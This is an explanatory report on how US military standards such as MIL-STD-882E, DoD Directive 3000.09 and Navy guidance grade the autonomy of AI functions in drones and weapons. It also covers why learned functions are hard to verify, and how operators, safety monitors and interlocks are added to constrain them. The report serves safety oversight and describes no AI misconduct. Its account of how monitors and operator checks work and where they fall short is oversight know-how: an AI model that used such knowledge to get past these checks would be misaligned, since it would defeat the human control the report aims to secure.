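# Justifying the autonomy of AI functions in military systems, and adding human operators to reduce it

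## What an AI function is, and what it means to give it a level of autonomy

An AI function is a single task that an algorithm performs inside a larger system, such as steering a vehicle or recognising a target. Developers build the algorithm from sample data or from approximations such as simulations. The function's level of autonomy is how far it can act before a person or some other mechanism can stop the action or must complete it. Armed forces use AI functions in drones, missiles, air defences and software that proposes targets. Developers must sometimes explain in writing why a function has to act without a person, and whether they could add an operator to avoid this.

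The designers of an armed drone can choose a level of autonomy for each of its functions separately. The navigation function keeps the drone on course, the target recognition function draws a box around anything in the camera's pictures that looks like a tank, and the weapon release function sends the signal that launches a missile. The drone might fly for an hour with nobody at the controls, show its boxes to an operator on the ground, and hold its missile until the operator presses a switch. Calling the whole drone "autonomous" or "not autonomous" hides most of these differences. It also confuses the justification, because a good reason for letting the drone steer itself, such as a radio signal that fades behind hills, may be no reason for letting it fire.

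Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, who work on safety for the US Navy, divide up an invented robot in the same way in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (2021). The robot carries a hazardous package to one particular person. For most of the journey it follows satellite-navigation waypoints using ordinary code. At a set distance from the recipient, a switching function hands the steering to a neural network, which looks for the recipient's side profile and steers the robot towards it. Another learned function adjusts speed and direction so that two robots arrive together. No person steers at any stage, but only the last stretch of the navigation is learned. So a function can be "AI" or "autonomous" without being both.

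### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and officers usually describe the operator's role in relation to a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With an operator in the loop, the system doesn't act until the operator approves. With an operator on the loop, the system acts unless the operator stops it. With the operator out of the loop, a person activates the function but can't intervene afterwards, so they control it only by choosing beforehand where, when and with what settings to activate it.

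In-the-loop and on-the-loop control differ in what happens when the operator does nothing, whether from distraction or because the radio has failed. A drone with an operator in the loop does not fire its missile, while a drone with an operator on the loop does. An operator in the loop can therefore veto an action by staying silent, but the function has to wait for the operator's approval. An operator on the loop can stop an action only by noticing the problem, deciding to intervene, and getting a command through before the action is complete.

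The same arrangement rarely applies to every function in a system. Within the same minute, the drone's operator might be out of the loop for obstacle avoidance, on the loop for the route and in the loop for weapon release.

Official usage is looser than these definitions. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, describes a revised US targeting doctrine in which today's "human in the loop" systems are those "in which a human initiates actions". The expected move is to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". But initiating an action differs from approving it. If software proposes a target and waits for a person's consent, engineers would say the person is in the loop, even though the software initiated the action. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational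 decisions", but that statement doesn't specify which functions make such decisions.

### Two official vocabularies that share words

Two US documents grade autonomy but use some of the same words for different things. *MIL-STD-882E*, the military's system safety standard, covers accidents, meaning unintended death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. Engineers who apply it give each software function a software control category (SCC) from 1 to 5, and a higher number means less autonomy. The standard dates from 2012, and the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) is the current edition.

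| SCC | Name | What the software does | A drone function that might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no chance for anyone or anything to detect a fault and step in safely | Guiding a missile that nobody can recall |
| 2 | Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene; or displays information on which an operator must act at once | Flying the drone while a separate unit can cut the engine |
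| 3 | Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a control entity must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions; redundant, independent safeguards cover each hazard | Commanding weapon release, where the operator must also close a separate switch |
| 4 | Influential | Supplies safety-related information, but no accident follows if the operator ignores it | Advising the pilot of a calmer route |
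| 5 | No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies safety information | Sorting video for the archive after landing |

Software that only displays information can still rank high on this scale. If an operator decides whether to fire by looking at the recogniser's boxes, those boxes are safety-critical information, and the recogniser belongs in SCC 3 only if there are several independent safeguards against a wrong or missing box.

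The "control entity" in the table can be a human or a piece of software. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), which supplements the standard for unmanned vehicles, uses the term for both and reserves "operator" for humans. An engineer can therefore reduce a function's autonomy, in the safety standard's sense, without adding a person. With the right safeguards, a separately built computer that must confirm each command may be enough. Engineers then combine the SCC with the severity of the possible accident to determine how much analysis and testing the function needs.

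The other document is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It sorts weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the targets. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets with no further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The directive also defines operator-supervised autonomous weapons, in which an operator can break off an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. These still count as autonomous because they will attack if the operator does nothing. Many autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding, which semi-autonomous weapons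 do not need.

The Department of Defense directive and *MIL-STD-882E* classify a "fire and forget" missile differently. An operator picks out a tank and launches the missile, whose seeker then finds the tank and steers towards it. In this example, nobody can call the missile back. Under the directive, this is a semi-autonomous weapon system, since a person selected the target and the software only homes in on it. Under *MIL-STD-882E*, the guidance function is in SCC 1, autonomous, because it controls an explosive object and nothing can intervene if it goes wrong. Both labels are correct, because the first depends on whether a person chose the target and the second on whether anything can still prevent an accident.

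The difference between the labels matters if the seeker locks on to a bus parked near the tank. The directive addresses this risk only by requiring crews to use tactics that maximise the probability that nothing except the selected target is in the seeker's view when it switches on. This precaution is sensible, but it gives nobody a way to correct the missile in flight.

The reverse mismatch is also possible. Suppose a ship's gun selects and fires at incoming missiles while a sailor watches, ready to override it. The directive would class this gun as an autonomous weapon system. Its engagement function could still be in SCC 2, provided the sailor has time to act and the override does not depend on the software it is meant to stop. The two documents also differ in scope. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it has no class for a supply drone's self-steering. That function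 still has an SCC, because the drone could fall on people.

A written justification that calls a function "semi-autonomous" without specifying the sense is therefore ambiguous. Using "semi-autonomous software" for SCC 2 and "semi-autonomous weapon system" for the directive's class avoids the confusion. The terms are even less settled outside these documents. According to the summary of Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, "no one can agree on what 'autonomous weapons' means". The directive's wording may also change. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA en el establecimiento de objetivos militares*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report.

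### Why learned software is harder to check

Nagy and colleagues point out that an engineer assigns an SCC in the same way whether or not the function is learned. Machine learning does change how much anyone can find out about the function's behaviour before it goes into service.

Their test for spotting such functions gives a function one point if its developers built the algorithm from approximations, such as simulated data, instead of an equation that accurately represents the physics. It also gives one point if the developers built it from samples that cover only some of the inputs it could receive. They call any function that scores at least one point an "AI Type" that needs extra scrutiny. They illustrate the second criterion with a regression line, one of the simplest learned functions. If the plot already contained every point that could ever occur, ordinary code could replace the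 line. Developers therefore turn to learning when they expect the function to receive inputs they do not have, and nobody has seen how it performs on those inputs.

Engineers have good ways to examine the logic of ordinary software. Suppose a programmer writes a rule that the drone releases its weapon if the operator has consented, the altitude is above 300 metres, and no friendly beacon is in range. A reviewer can read the rule and notice that it doesn't check for, say, a damaged launcher. Testers can then apply modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires them to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough here. In one, all three conditions hold and the drone releases the weapon. In each of the others, a single condition fails and the drone doesn't release it. If the programmer had reversed the beacon check by mistake, these tests would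 expose the error.

A neural network that recognises tanks has little code for a reviewer to read. The program repeatedly multiplies pixel values by stored numbers and adds up the results. Whatever the network has learned about tanks is in those numbers, of which there may be millions, and they were produced by training rather than written by a programmer. A reviewer can confirm that the multiplication is right, and testers can exercise every line of the program, without learning whether the network will mistake a tractor for a tank.

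Testers also cannot test every possible input. Nagy and colleagues accept that exhaustive testing is possible in theory for some learned designs, but judge that it would take too much computing time for nearly all of them, even small ones. For example, a picture of eight pixels by eight, each either black or white, has 2<sup>64</sup> possible versions, or about 18 billion billion. Testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years, and a drone's camera produces colour images with millions of pixels.

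So testers take samples, and their results hold for conditions like the ones they sampled. For the delivery robot, the developers have many synthetic images of the recipient's profile but only some real ones, and the houses, night lighting and rain in the background are also synthetic. On a real street, the robot may encounter a kind of rain that the simulation lacked and a passer-by whose profile is much like the recipient's. A standard image classifier will still give an answer, because it can only choose among the classes it has. If it mistakes the passer-by for the recipient, the robot gives a stranger a dangerous package, which the three researchers rate as a catastrophic accident.

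They conclude that current methods cannot analyse a trained system. This is slightly overstated, since mathematicians can prove limited properties of small networks, but it seems justified at least for recognition functions. A proof needs an exact statement of what should hold, and nobody can specify in pixels what makes a picture show the right person.

They therefore advise that, unless better techniques arrive, the most effective way to gain confidence in a learned function is to make less depend on it, by limiting the harm it can do or by lowering its autonomy. An operator who must approve the delivery can catch the robot's mistake even if no one knows why the network made it, as long as the operator can tell it is a mistake.

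### Reasons for autonomy, and conditions for a useful operator

Developers give four main reasons for letting a function act alone, some of which appear in official documents. According to the doctrine that NDTV describes, "the speed of future warfare" may require completely autonomous systems, and the Department of Defense guide to unmanned systems warns that wider sets of sensors and faster data processing will push the limits of safe human control. Each reason corresponds to a condition that an added operator would have to meet.

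- Speed: events may move faster than a person can react. The operator needs enough time to decide.
- Lost communications: jamming or terrain may cut the vehicle off from its crew. The operator needs a working link.
- Too many vehicles: a force may field more of them than it has people to control. The operator needs attention to spare for the one that is going wrong.
- Too much data: sensors and intelligence files may hold more than any staff could read. The operator needs independent judgement, with grounds for a decision other than the machine's own output.

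## MIL-STD-882E: how more autonomy creates more safety work

Engineers on US military programmes use MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012), to decide how thoroughly to check a software function. The level of checking depends on how bad an accident the function could cause and how much control it has over the hardware. Giving a function more autonomy increases its control, and therefore the checking it needs. Developers can sometimes reduce this work by adding an operator.

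For hardware, engineers combine the severity of an accident with its probability, which they can estimate from records such as how many valves fail in a million openings. Programmers usually write software for one application, so no such record exists. MIL-STD-882E concludes that the probability of a software failure cannot be based on historical data, and it uses the software function's degree of control instead. Engineers meet the same problem when they draw fault trees, which are diagrams of the failures that together cause an accident. Conference slides from the NDIA, a defence industry association, quote the joint services' handbook as saying that, without supporting analysis, engineers must set the probability of a software error to one.

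### From severity and control to a list of tasks

Engineers first ask what the worst result of a failure could be. Any one of the results in a row puts the failure in that row's category.

| Severity | Injury or illness | Environmental damage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people possibly in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
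| Marginal | At least one lost working day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

One possible death is enough to put a function in the top severity category, catastrophic, so almost any function that can launch a weapon or steer a heavy vehicle near people belongs there. A function that could crash a $10 million drone also belongs there, even if the drone would hit an empty field.

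Next, the engineers place the function in an SCC. The severity and the SCC determine the software criticality index (SwCI), which runs from 1 (the most demanding) to 5.

| SCC | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous (nothing can safely intervene) | SwCI 1 | SwCI 1 | SwCI 3 | SwCI 4 |
| 2, semi-autonomous (time to intervene, or a display that needs immediate action) | SwCI 1 | SwCI 2 | SwCI 3 | SwCI 4 |
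| 3, redundant fault tolerant | SwCI 2 | SwCI 3 | SwCI 4 | SwCI 4 |
| 4, influential | SwCI 3 | SwCI 4 | SwCI 4 | SwCI 4 |
| 5, no safety impact | SwCI 5 | SwCI 5 | SwCI 5 | SwCI 5 |

The SwCI determines how much analysis and testing a function's developers must do, which is called the level of rigor. It does not measure risk. A function with SwCI 1 may be acceptable, but its developers have to do more to show that it is.

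| SwCI | Tasks the programme must complete | Risk level on record if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High |
| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious |
| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium |
| 4 | Carry out safety-specific tests | Low |
| 5 | Nothing further, once safety engineers have confirmed that the function has no effect on safety | None |

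### One function in four designs

Suppose the developers of an armed drone train a neural network to decide from camera images when to send the launch signal. They begin with a functional hazard analysis, a table of each function, the ways it could fail and the results. They consider whether the function could act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, degrade, or respond wrongly to events. One row might record that the network sends the signal while the camera shows a friendly truck. The severity is catastrophic because soldiers in the truck could die. The operator's role affects the SCC but not the severity.

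In the simplest design, the missile launches as soon as the network sends the signal. Nothing can intervene, so the function is in SCC 1 and has SwCI 1. The team must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test in depth.

The team then adds a ten-second delay and a cancel button, wired to a separate unit that can block the launch. An operator now has time to intervene, so the function moves to SCC 2. But the SwCI stays at 1, so the team has as much work as before. The button would have reduced the work only if the worst possible accident were rated critical, because SCC 2 then gives SwCI 2.

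In a third design, the missile can't launch until the operator closes a switch. The operator first looks at the target through a thermal camera that the network does not use. Two other units, both running ordinary code, block any launch outside a mapped area or near a friendly radio beacon. This function can qualify for SCC 3, which gives it SwCI 2, so the standard no longer requires analysis of the code.

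The team could go further and let the network only suggest where to look, while the operator finds and checks every target by other means. That would probably be SCC 4, with SwCI 3, and the team would no longer have to analyze the design either. But the network would then do much less of the crew's work.

### Why code analysis works for rules and fails for neural networks

The list of tasks for SwCI 1, the most demanding level, names no technique for analysing code. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), the official implementation guide, gives more detail. Under the guide, engineers working on software at this level choose which functions and modules to examine, set the objectives of the analysis, and then analyse the code. Programmes can tailor the guide's table of tasks if the buyer and the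 developer both approve.

Software at this level must often meet modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Civil aviation authorities expect it for the most critical software in airliners. Although MC/DC is strictly a testing standard, testers need access to the code to apply it, so a team that no longer has to analyse code will usually drop MC/DC too.

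Weaker measures can miss simple mistakes. For example, a drone might have to cut its engine if the operator presses a stop button, or if the drone has both left its permitted area and lost its radio link. A tester might try the rule once with only the button pressed and once with nothing wrong, and so see the engine both stop and keep running. But if the programmer typed "or" instead of "and" between the area and the link, the program would still pass both tests. The drone would then cut its engine whenever it lost its radio link, even inside its permitted area.

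Testers can satisfy MC/DC for this rule with four tests.

| Test | Stop pressed | Outside area | Link lost | Engine should stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | No | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | No | No |
| D | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

A and B differ only in the area, A and C only in the link, and B and D only in the button. Test B exposes the programmer's mistake, because the faulty program stops the engine when the link alone fails. The method also stays practical as rules grow. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations of inputs, but testers can usually satisfy MC/DC with eleven tests.

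The code that runs a trained network contains few decisions of this kind. At the end it may compare the score for "tank" with a threshold such as 0.8, which is one condition and needs two tests. A picture of a tank that scores 0.95 and a picture of an empty road that scores 0.03 satisfy MC/DC for the comparison, but the tester still doesn't know how a friendly truck would score.

Testers could instead treat each artificial neuron as a decision, since in many networks a neuron passes on a signal only when its weighted inputs add up to more than zero. This would take a great many tests, but the bigger problem is that nobody wrote a requirement for any of these neurons. An engineer who finds that the stop button changes the result can check the rule to confirm that it should, but has no such rule to check when the 48,112th neuron changes the result.

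### The incentive to add an operator

A team that cannot complete its tasks does not have to abandon the function, but it must record the gap as a risk. For SwCI 1, that risk is High. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk, which a representative of the future users must also agree to. Extra funding is usually enough to complete the work for ordinary code, but it may not be for a neural network.

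With an operator added, as in the third design above, the team no longer has to analyse the code. It still has to check the requirements, architecture and design, and to test in depth, but engineers know how to do much of this for a learned function. They can examine what the network has to recognise, the system around it, how they chose its training pictures, and how it performs on new ones. For a learned function that could kill someone, adding an operator may be the only way to lower the required level of rigor to one the team can meet.

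It may also fall short. A strict reviewer could object that a trained network's design is nearly as opaque as its code, and the team would then record a Serious risk instead of a High one. Even that gain can be lost, because AEDC (2026), an Air Force test organisation, treats Serious risks as High in its supplement to the service's safety rules.

A person is not always necessary, either. A separate computer can complete the command instead, a smaller warhead might reduce the severity in some cases, and the buyer may agree to different tasks. None of these changes makes the network better at telling trucks from tanks, but the team has less to prove about the network because something else is supposed to catch its mistakes.

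### When an operator earns the lower category

An approval switch alone doesn't put a function in SCC 3, because the category also requires redundant, independent safeguards against each hazard. Under the notes to the definition, safety-significant information must come from redundant sources, and the safeguards must be able to respond in the time available.

An operator who has to approve a launch might see only the network's picture of a truck, with a box around it labelled "tank". The operator then has no information except what comes from the function that may be wrong. An engineer who reads the definition strictly would leave this function in SCC 2 at best. Since someone could die, its SwCI would be 1, the same as with no switch.

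An operator who has to react to a display is even less able to prevent an accident. Suppose a drone's software watches for other aircraft and shows a warning, at which the operator must dive at once. Under the standard, this software can be SCC 2, because the aircraft may collide if the warning is missing or late. The developers may still be tempted to call it advisory and claim SCC 4, because a person makes the manoeuvre. Unlike the operator at the launch switch, this operator cannot prevent an accident by doing nothing, and may not know that there is anything to react to.

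The standard's note on this second case assumes that the time available "does not exceed" the time needed for an adequate response. Read literally, this means that the operator has no time to spare and perhaps too little, but the drafters may have intended the opposite. Developers who use this definition would do better to measure both times than to rely on the wording.

The notes also refer to software complexity, which developers of neural networks could overlook. Those for SCC 1 mention interacting parallel processors, while those for SCC 2 describe moderately complex software with no parallel processing or few interfaces. Neural networks usually run on chips that do thousands of multiplications at once, so a cautious reviewer could question a claim to SCC 2 even if an operator has time to intervene.

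### How well the operator performs

The main objection to the scheme is that an SCC reflects the design on paper, not how well the operator performs. Engineers assign it based on the software's authority and the safeguards around it, so a function can get the same category whether its operator spots every friendly truck or approves every target the software proposes. In the second case, the team has dropped its code analysis, relying on a check that the operator isn't making. This is a real possibility because people readily accept a machine's proposals.

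Other parts of the standard partly answer this objection. Teams must validate by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection that every safety measure they select is effective, and an operator's approval is surely such a measure. They must also prefer designs that remove a hazard, followed by engineered safeguards, warning devices, and finally procedures and training. They should avoid relying on procedures and training alone where an accident could be catastrophic or critical.

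An optional appendix gives example criteria for the risk from a software defect, based on how many safeguards remain once the defect has occurred. The risk is Serious if only one independent interlock or human action stands between the defect and a catastrophic accident, Medium if there are two, and Low if there are three. A single operator is therefore not enough to bring the risk below Serious, which seems right. It is less reassuring that the criteria count a human action as much as an interlock, with no deduction for a tired or hurried person.

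The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities include an analysis of operating and support hazards in their list of analyses for the contract. Under their process, engineers consider human error, along with hardware and software, as a possible cause of each hazard. Once the system is in service, they look for new hazards that arise from the way people use it.

These steps give a team several chances to discover that its operators perform badly, and it would then have to record a higher risk. But the matrix has no entry for operator performance, so a poor result does not automatically restore the code analysis that the operator's presence removed. Developers who want SCC 3 because of an operator should therefore test that operator first, with friendly trucks mixed in among the tanks, and treat the category as provisional until they have the results.

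### A revision still to come

MIL-STD-882E contains no guidance on AI, as Green (2023) pointed out in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, which he presented at a conference of defence engineers as his own views and not the Pentagon's. He reported that an Air Force headquarters had drafted a successor, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021. The draft's cover letter said that safety analysts had for years assumed deterministic software, and called the existing guidance on AI and machine learning "woefully lacking". A lack of determinism may be the wrong complaint, since a trained network with fixed weights will usually give the same answer to the same image. The difficulty is predicting how it will respond to new images.

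According to Green, the draft brought AI into the software safety process and defined some tasks for contractors. The drafters also planned an AI criticality matrix and an AI criticality index, presumably as counterparts to the existing software matrix and SwCI, but had not finished either.

The Pentagon set up a working group in 2021 to decide whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt one from outside government. Hales (2023) reports in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that the group identified 31 outside standards, found only one worth a full evaluation, and rejected it in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix. In September 2023 the Pentagon issued Change 1 to MIL-STD-882E to add the protection of civilians, but none of the edits Hales lists affects the software tables.

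A year later, the Pentagon still had not decided whether to revise the standard. DeLuca and Vega, of its engineering office, reported in their October 2024 slides on *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical team had found 62 gaps in it. If the working group recommended a revision and the Defense Standardization Council approved it, the Air Force would prepare 882F and then plan another version, 882G.

The Pentagon had probably not published 882F by May 2026, because AEDC was still working from Change 1 in the supplement it issued that month. The Department of Defense's undated web page *System Safety Engineering* also lists the update among the working group's current tasks. The new edition's requirements for AI therefore remain uncertain, and the draft Green describes is more than five years old.

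Parts of the armed forces have begun to fill the gap. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) advises aircraft programmes on how to adapt their certification criteria when AI supports a safety-critical function. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) presents changes to how the safety office of the Army's aviation and missile command assesses risk. Navy engineers have drawn up extra tasks for developers of learned functions, who must explain why a function has to act alone and look for a place to add an operator.

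## The US Navy's tasks for justifying autonomy and looking for a place for an operator

The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity (NOSSA), which certifies that the US Navy's weapons are safe, has funded research into how engineers should assess AI functions. It wanted guidance in place before programmes began to buy weapons with such functions. In 2021, Nagy and Sivapragasam proposed adding three columns to the functional hazard analysis, in which developers would record whether a function counts as AI, why ordinary code would not do, and why the function has to act alone. *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (Nagy, 2022) turned the columns into documents that a contractor would have to deliver. Nagy's slides of the same title (2022) list 14 level-of-rigor tasks for learned functions.

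All of this is advice from the two papers, and both carry a disclaimer that their views are not the policy of the Navy or the Department of Defense.

For a function that could kill someone, Nagy and Sivapragasam advise developers to aim for SCC 3, which does not require code analysis. They expect this to be difficult because a learned function is often the only part of a system that examines the data and makes a decision. They also found that many current designs contain nothing that actively lowers such a function's autonomy.

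### Four questions for the developer

Developers begin with the AI Type score, which gives one point for approximations and one for incomplete samples. One point leads to the same further work as two, so the score is effectively a yes-or-no test. If the algorithm is a neural network with three or more layers, the developers also record whether they have enough data to train it. If they don't, they say whether they considered an older and simpler method, such as logistic regression.

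The test also flags functions that do not use machine learning. In Nagy's examples, a function can earn a point because it calculates a time from an average speed or treats every altitude above a threshold as "high". A decision tree that programmers write from interviews with experts can also earn one, since the experts will describe only some of the situations it could meet. Few people would call these functions AI, and a team that applied the test strictly would have to fill in extra columns for much ordinary software. That extra work is better than letting a learned function escape scrutiny because its developers called it an "optimiser".

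The developers then explain why the function needs AI. They ask whether they could divide the inputs into smaller groups and write ordinary code for each. For example, a walking robot might use conventional balance equations on level pavement and need a neural network only on rubble. The network would then control the robot for less of the journey, and engineers could read the code that controls the rest. Nagy advises using ordinary code if it can do the whole job.

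Next comes the autonomy. Developers must explain why the function needs its chosen level and not a lower one, so the burden of proof is on those who want less supervision. They document how the design can or cannot include an operator in the loop, or conventional hardware or software, as a check on the function. If no check is possible, Nagy and Sivapragasam want them to document five further points:

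- the weaknesses of the technique, such as its expected success rate, the bias that approximations add, and how well the samples represent the full range of inputs;
- how they generate the training data (from real events, simulation or both) and why those sources are valid;
- where the training data come from, and whether there are enough;
- whether an independent outsider will review the training, validation and test data, and why or why not;
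- whether an independent outsider will validate the success rate against that of other AI functions in industry, and why or why not.

From the answers, a reviewer would learn a lot about the data but very little about the mission. These points are described as documenting "operational limitations", but they omit three things a careful developer would add: how long the function will act alone, how far it can travel and who might be nearby.

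In 2021, Nagy called for completing the list only if the design could not provide a check, but in 2022 widened this to include designs with "limited" checks. A team therefore can't avoid the questions by adding an operator who would catch only some of the errors.

The developers must also determine whether they can insert another control entity, such as a human operator, into the loop. This task overlaps with justifying the autonomy, but it prompts them to look for another design rather than defend the one they already have in mind.

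To answer it, Nagy suggests Interdependency Analysis, a method for deciding which functions suit a machine and which suit a person. The developers list each AI function and the people and machines involved in it. They describe how the person and the machine can observe, predict and direct each other's behaviour. They map the paths through the function, choose measurements to support their judgements, and walk through the possible failures. For a drone's target recogniser, they might find that the picture reaches the operator three seconds late, so the operator could give approval without seeing that someone has just entered the street.

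### The meaning of "reduce the SCC"

Nagy and Sivapragasam worded the operator question confusingly. They asked whether an operator could "reduce the SCC", but a function with less autonomy has a higher SCC number. A developer who took the phrase literally might move a function from SCC 3 to SCC 2, giving it more autonomy. The paper's abstract correctly describes the aim as decreasing autonomy and increasing the SCC. By "reduce", they probably meant reducing the software's control rather than the number.

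In 2022 Nagy changed the phrase to "reduce the autonomy", which is clearer. A developer can avoid the problem by giving both numbers, as in "the operator moves this function from SCC 2 to SCC 3".

### Fourteen tasks and one contract document

The 14 tasks run through five stages of development: requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm coding, and testing.

| Task | What the developers do | Stages |
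|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score whether the function is an AI Type | Requirements |
| 2 | Justify AI over ordinary code | Requirements |
| 3 | Justify the level of autonomy | Requirements |
| 4 | Discuss good practice, including whether an operator can be inserted | Requirements, architecture, testing |
| 5–7 | Check that the training data have the right content, mix and quantity | Requirements, architecture, coding |
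| 8 | Set aside random test data before any developer uses them | Requirements, testing |
| 9 | State how well the function should perform when inputs are missing | Requirements, design, testing |
| 10–12 | Measure the function's errors and tune it | Design, with some repeated in coding or testing |
| 13–14 | Analyse hazards in the subsystem and discuss how to develop the algorithm | Design, coding, testing |

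A team chooses its tasks according to how confident it needs to be in the function. Nagy defines five levels of confidence. At the highest, the team does all 14 tasks across all five stages. At the lowest, it does only the first four tasks, and only while writing the requirements. Even at the lowest level, the team has to justify the function's autonomy and look for a place for an operator.

The title of the third task refers to functions that are "autonomous or semi-autonomous". If Nagy means the safety standard's categories, the task covers SCC 1 and SCC 2.

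The first nine tasks go into an AI Development Plan. Nagy proposes that buyers include the plan in the contract data requirements list (CDRL), which sets out the documents a contractor must deliver. Contractors already deliver software development plans, but these vary widely in content, and he points out that several attempts to standardise them failed. The new plan would contain five kinds of document. The AI Justification Report has a section each for the AI Type score, the case for AI and the case for autonomy. The operator question belongs in a separate Best Practices Report, under the heading "Oversight".

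The two reports could contradict each other. One engineer might write in the justification that no operator can supervise the function, while a colleague identifies a good place for an operator in the other report. A buyer should read the two together.

Developers justify the autonomy once, at the requirements stage, when they may not have trained anything, so the "expected success rate" in their justification may be only a forecast. Under the higher confidence levels, they consider again during testing where an operator could be added, and it would be sensible to review the justification then too. If they forecast that a recogniser would be right 99 times in 100 and it was right only 90 times, the reasons for letting it act alone may no longer hold. Under the lowest level, no later task has them revisit the justification or the place for an operator.

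### Two robots with hazardous packages

Nagy and Sivapragasam worked out their recommendations using an invented example of delivery robots, two of which carry hazardous packages to the same person. Pickup trucks take the robots part of the way, and the robots walk the rest along routes from a mission planner that also uses machine learning. Each robot uses one network to look for the recipient and another to control how it walks. Once the robot recognises the recipient, the walking network slows it down, unfastens the package and extends the arms to offer it.

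The robots have to arrive together because the recipient won't wait for a late one. A late robot might then give its package to somebody else, which would be a catastrophic accident.

The table shows how a developer might justify the autonomy of two of these functions. Its entries and numbers are illustrative, and none come from the Navy papers.

| | Recognising the recipient | Controlling the walk |
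|---|---|---|
| AI Type score | 2: most images are synthetic, and they cover only some of what the camera could see | 2: the ground is simulated, and it covers only some of the surfaces the robot could meet |
| Why not ordinary code? | Nobody can write exact rules for one person's profile at night or in rain | Conventional equations worked on pavement but failed on loose gravel, so the network runs only off the pavement |
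| Can an operator check it? | Yes. The robot stops five metres away with the package locked, and an operator compares the live picture with photographs before approving the handover | No. The network corrects the robot's balance 200 times a second, and the robot can fall in under a second |
| Can anything else check it? | Yes. The lock also needs a one-time code, which the recipient types in | Yes. Separate software limits speed and slope, and a tilt sensor makes the robot crouch |
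| What if a check fails or nobody answers? | The package stays locked and both robots withdraw | The robot stays down with the package locked and calls for help |
| Known weaknesses | Only 40 real images in rain; an outside laboratory will review the test images | Three falls in 500 simulated kilometres; no tests on ice, so the planner avoids icy routes |
| Category claimed | SCC 3 | SCC 2 |

The recogniser's operator is in the loop, and the robot can wait for approval because a locked package five metres from a stranger is much less dangerous than an open one in the stranger's hands.

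The operator and the network share a camera. The operator would probably notice that a passer-by has the wrong face, but rain on the lens could mislead both. The code doesn't depend on the camera, so it may be the better safeguard. The operator is still useful in case a stranger has obtained the code.

Adding this operator could also create a new hazard. If the operator approves the first robot's handover at once but takes a minute to approve the second, the recipient could leave with one package and the second robot would be left among passers-by, which the timing function was meant to prevent. The developers could prevent this by keeping both packages locked until the operator has approved both handovers. They would probably notice the problem only if they looked at how the functions affect one another, so justifying each function separately is not enough.

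No operator could run the robot's walking control, but a person can choose its destination and order it to stop. That person is on the loop for the journey and out of the loop for each step. The stop command should make the robot crouch, because cutting the power in mid-stride would make it fall over with its package.

The category for the walking control is less satisfactory. If a fall could burst the package beside a pedestrian, the severity is catastrophic, and the team must still analyze the code even at SCC 2. The team can do little more about the autonomy, but it can reduce the severity. With a container strong enough to survive any fall, the worst accident might be a broken robot.

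### When no operator fits

The Department of Defense guide to unmanned systems introduced the term "deterministic checkpoint" for a point where a control entity reviews what the software plans to do. Some checkpoints require the control entity's approval before the software can act, while others allow the control entity to intervene. If the control entity is ordinary software, engineers can read and test it as usual, so they can trust the checkpoint even if they can't analyse the network it checks.

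The guide cites an arrangement for unmanned aircraft from ASTM, a standards body. A complex function, which may be a neural network, flies the aircraft while a separate safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with fixed limits. If the monitor detects a breach, it hands control to a simple recovery function. On the delivery robot, the monitor might find that the walking network has commanded three metres a second where the limit is one and a half. It would then switch to a short program that slows the robot and makes it crouch. The network could still make any kind of mistake below the speed limit, but engineers would know the robot's maximum speed in advance, provided the monitor works.

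A monitor can enforce only what it can measure. Speed, tilt and position are easy to measure, but it is harder to check whether the person in front of the robot is the recipient, because any program that could do so would itself need to recognise people.

Interlocks physically prevent an action until certain conditions hold. The robot's lock is one example, since a wrong signal from the recogniser has no effect while the package is locked. The guide's advice to load and energise weapons as late as possible works in a similar way. If a drone's missile has no power until the drone reaches the target area, a false launch signal on the way can't launch it.

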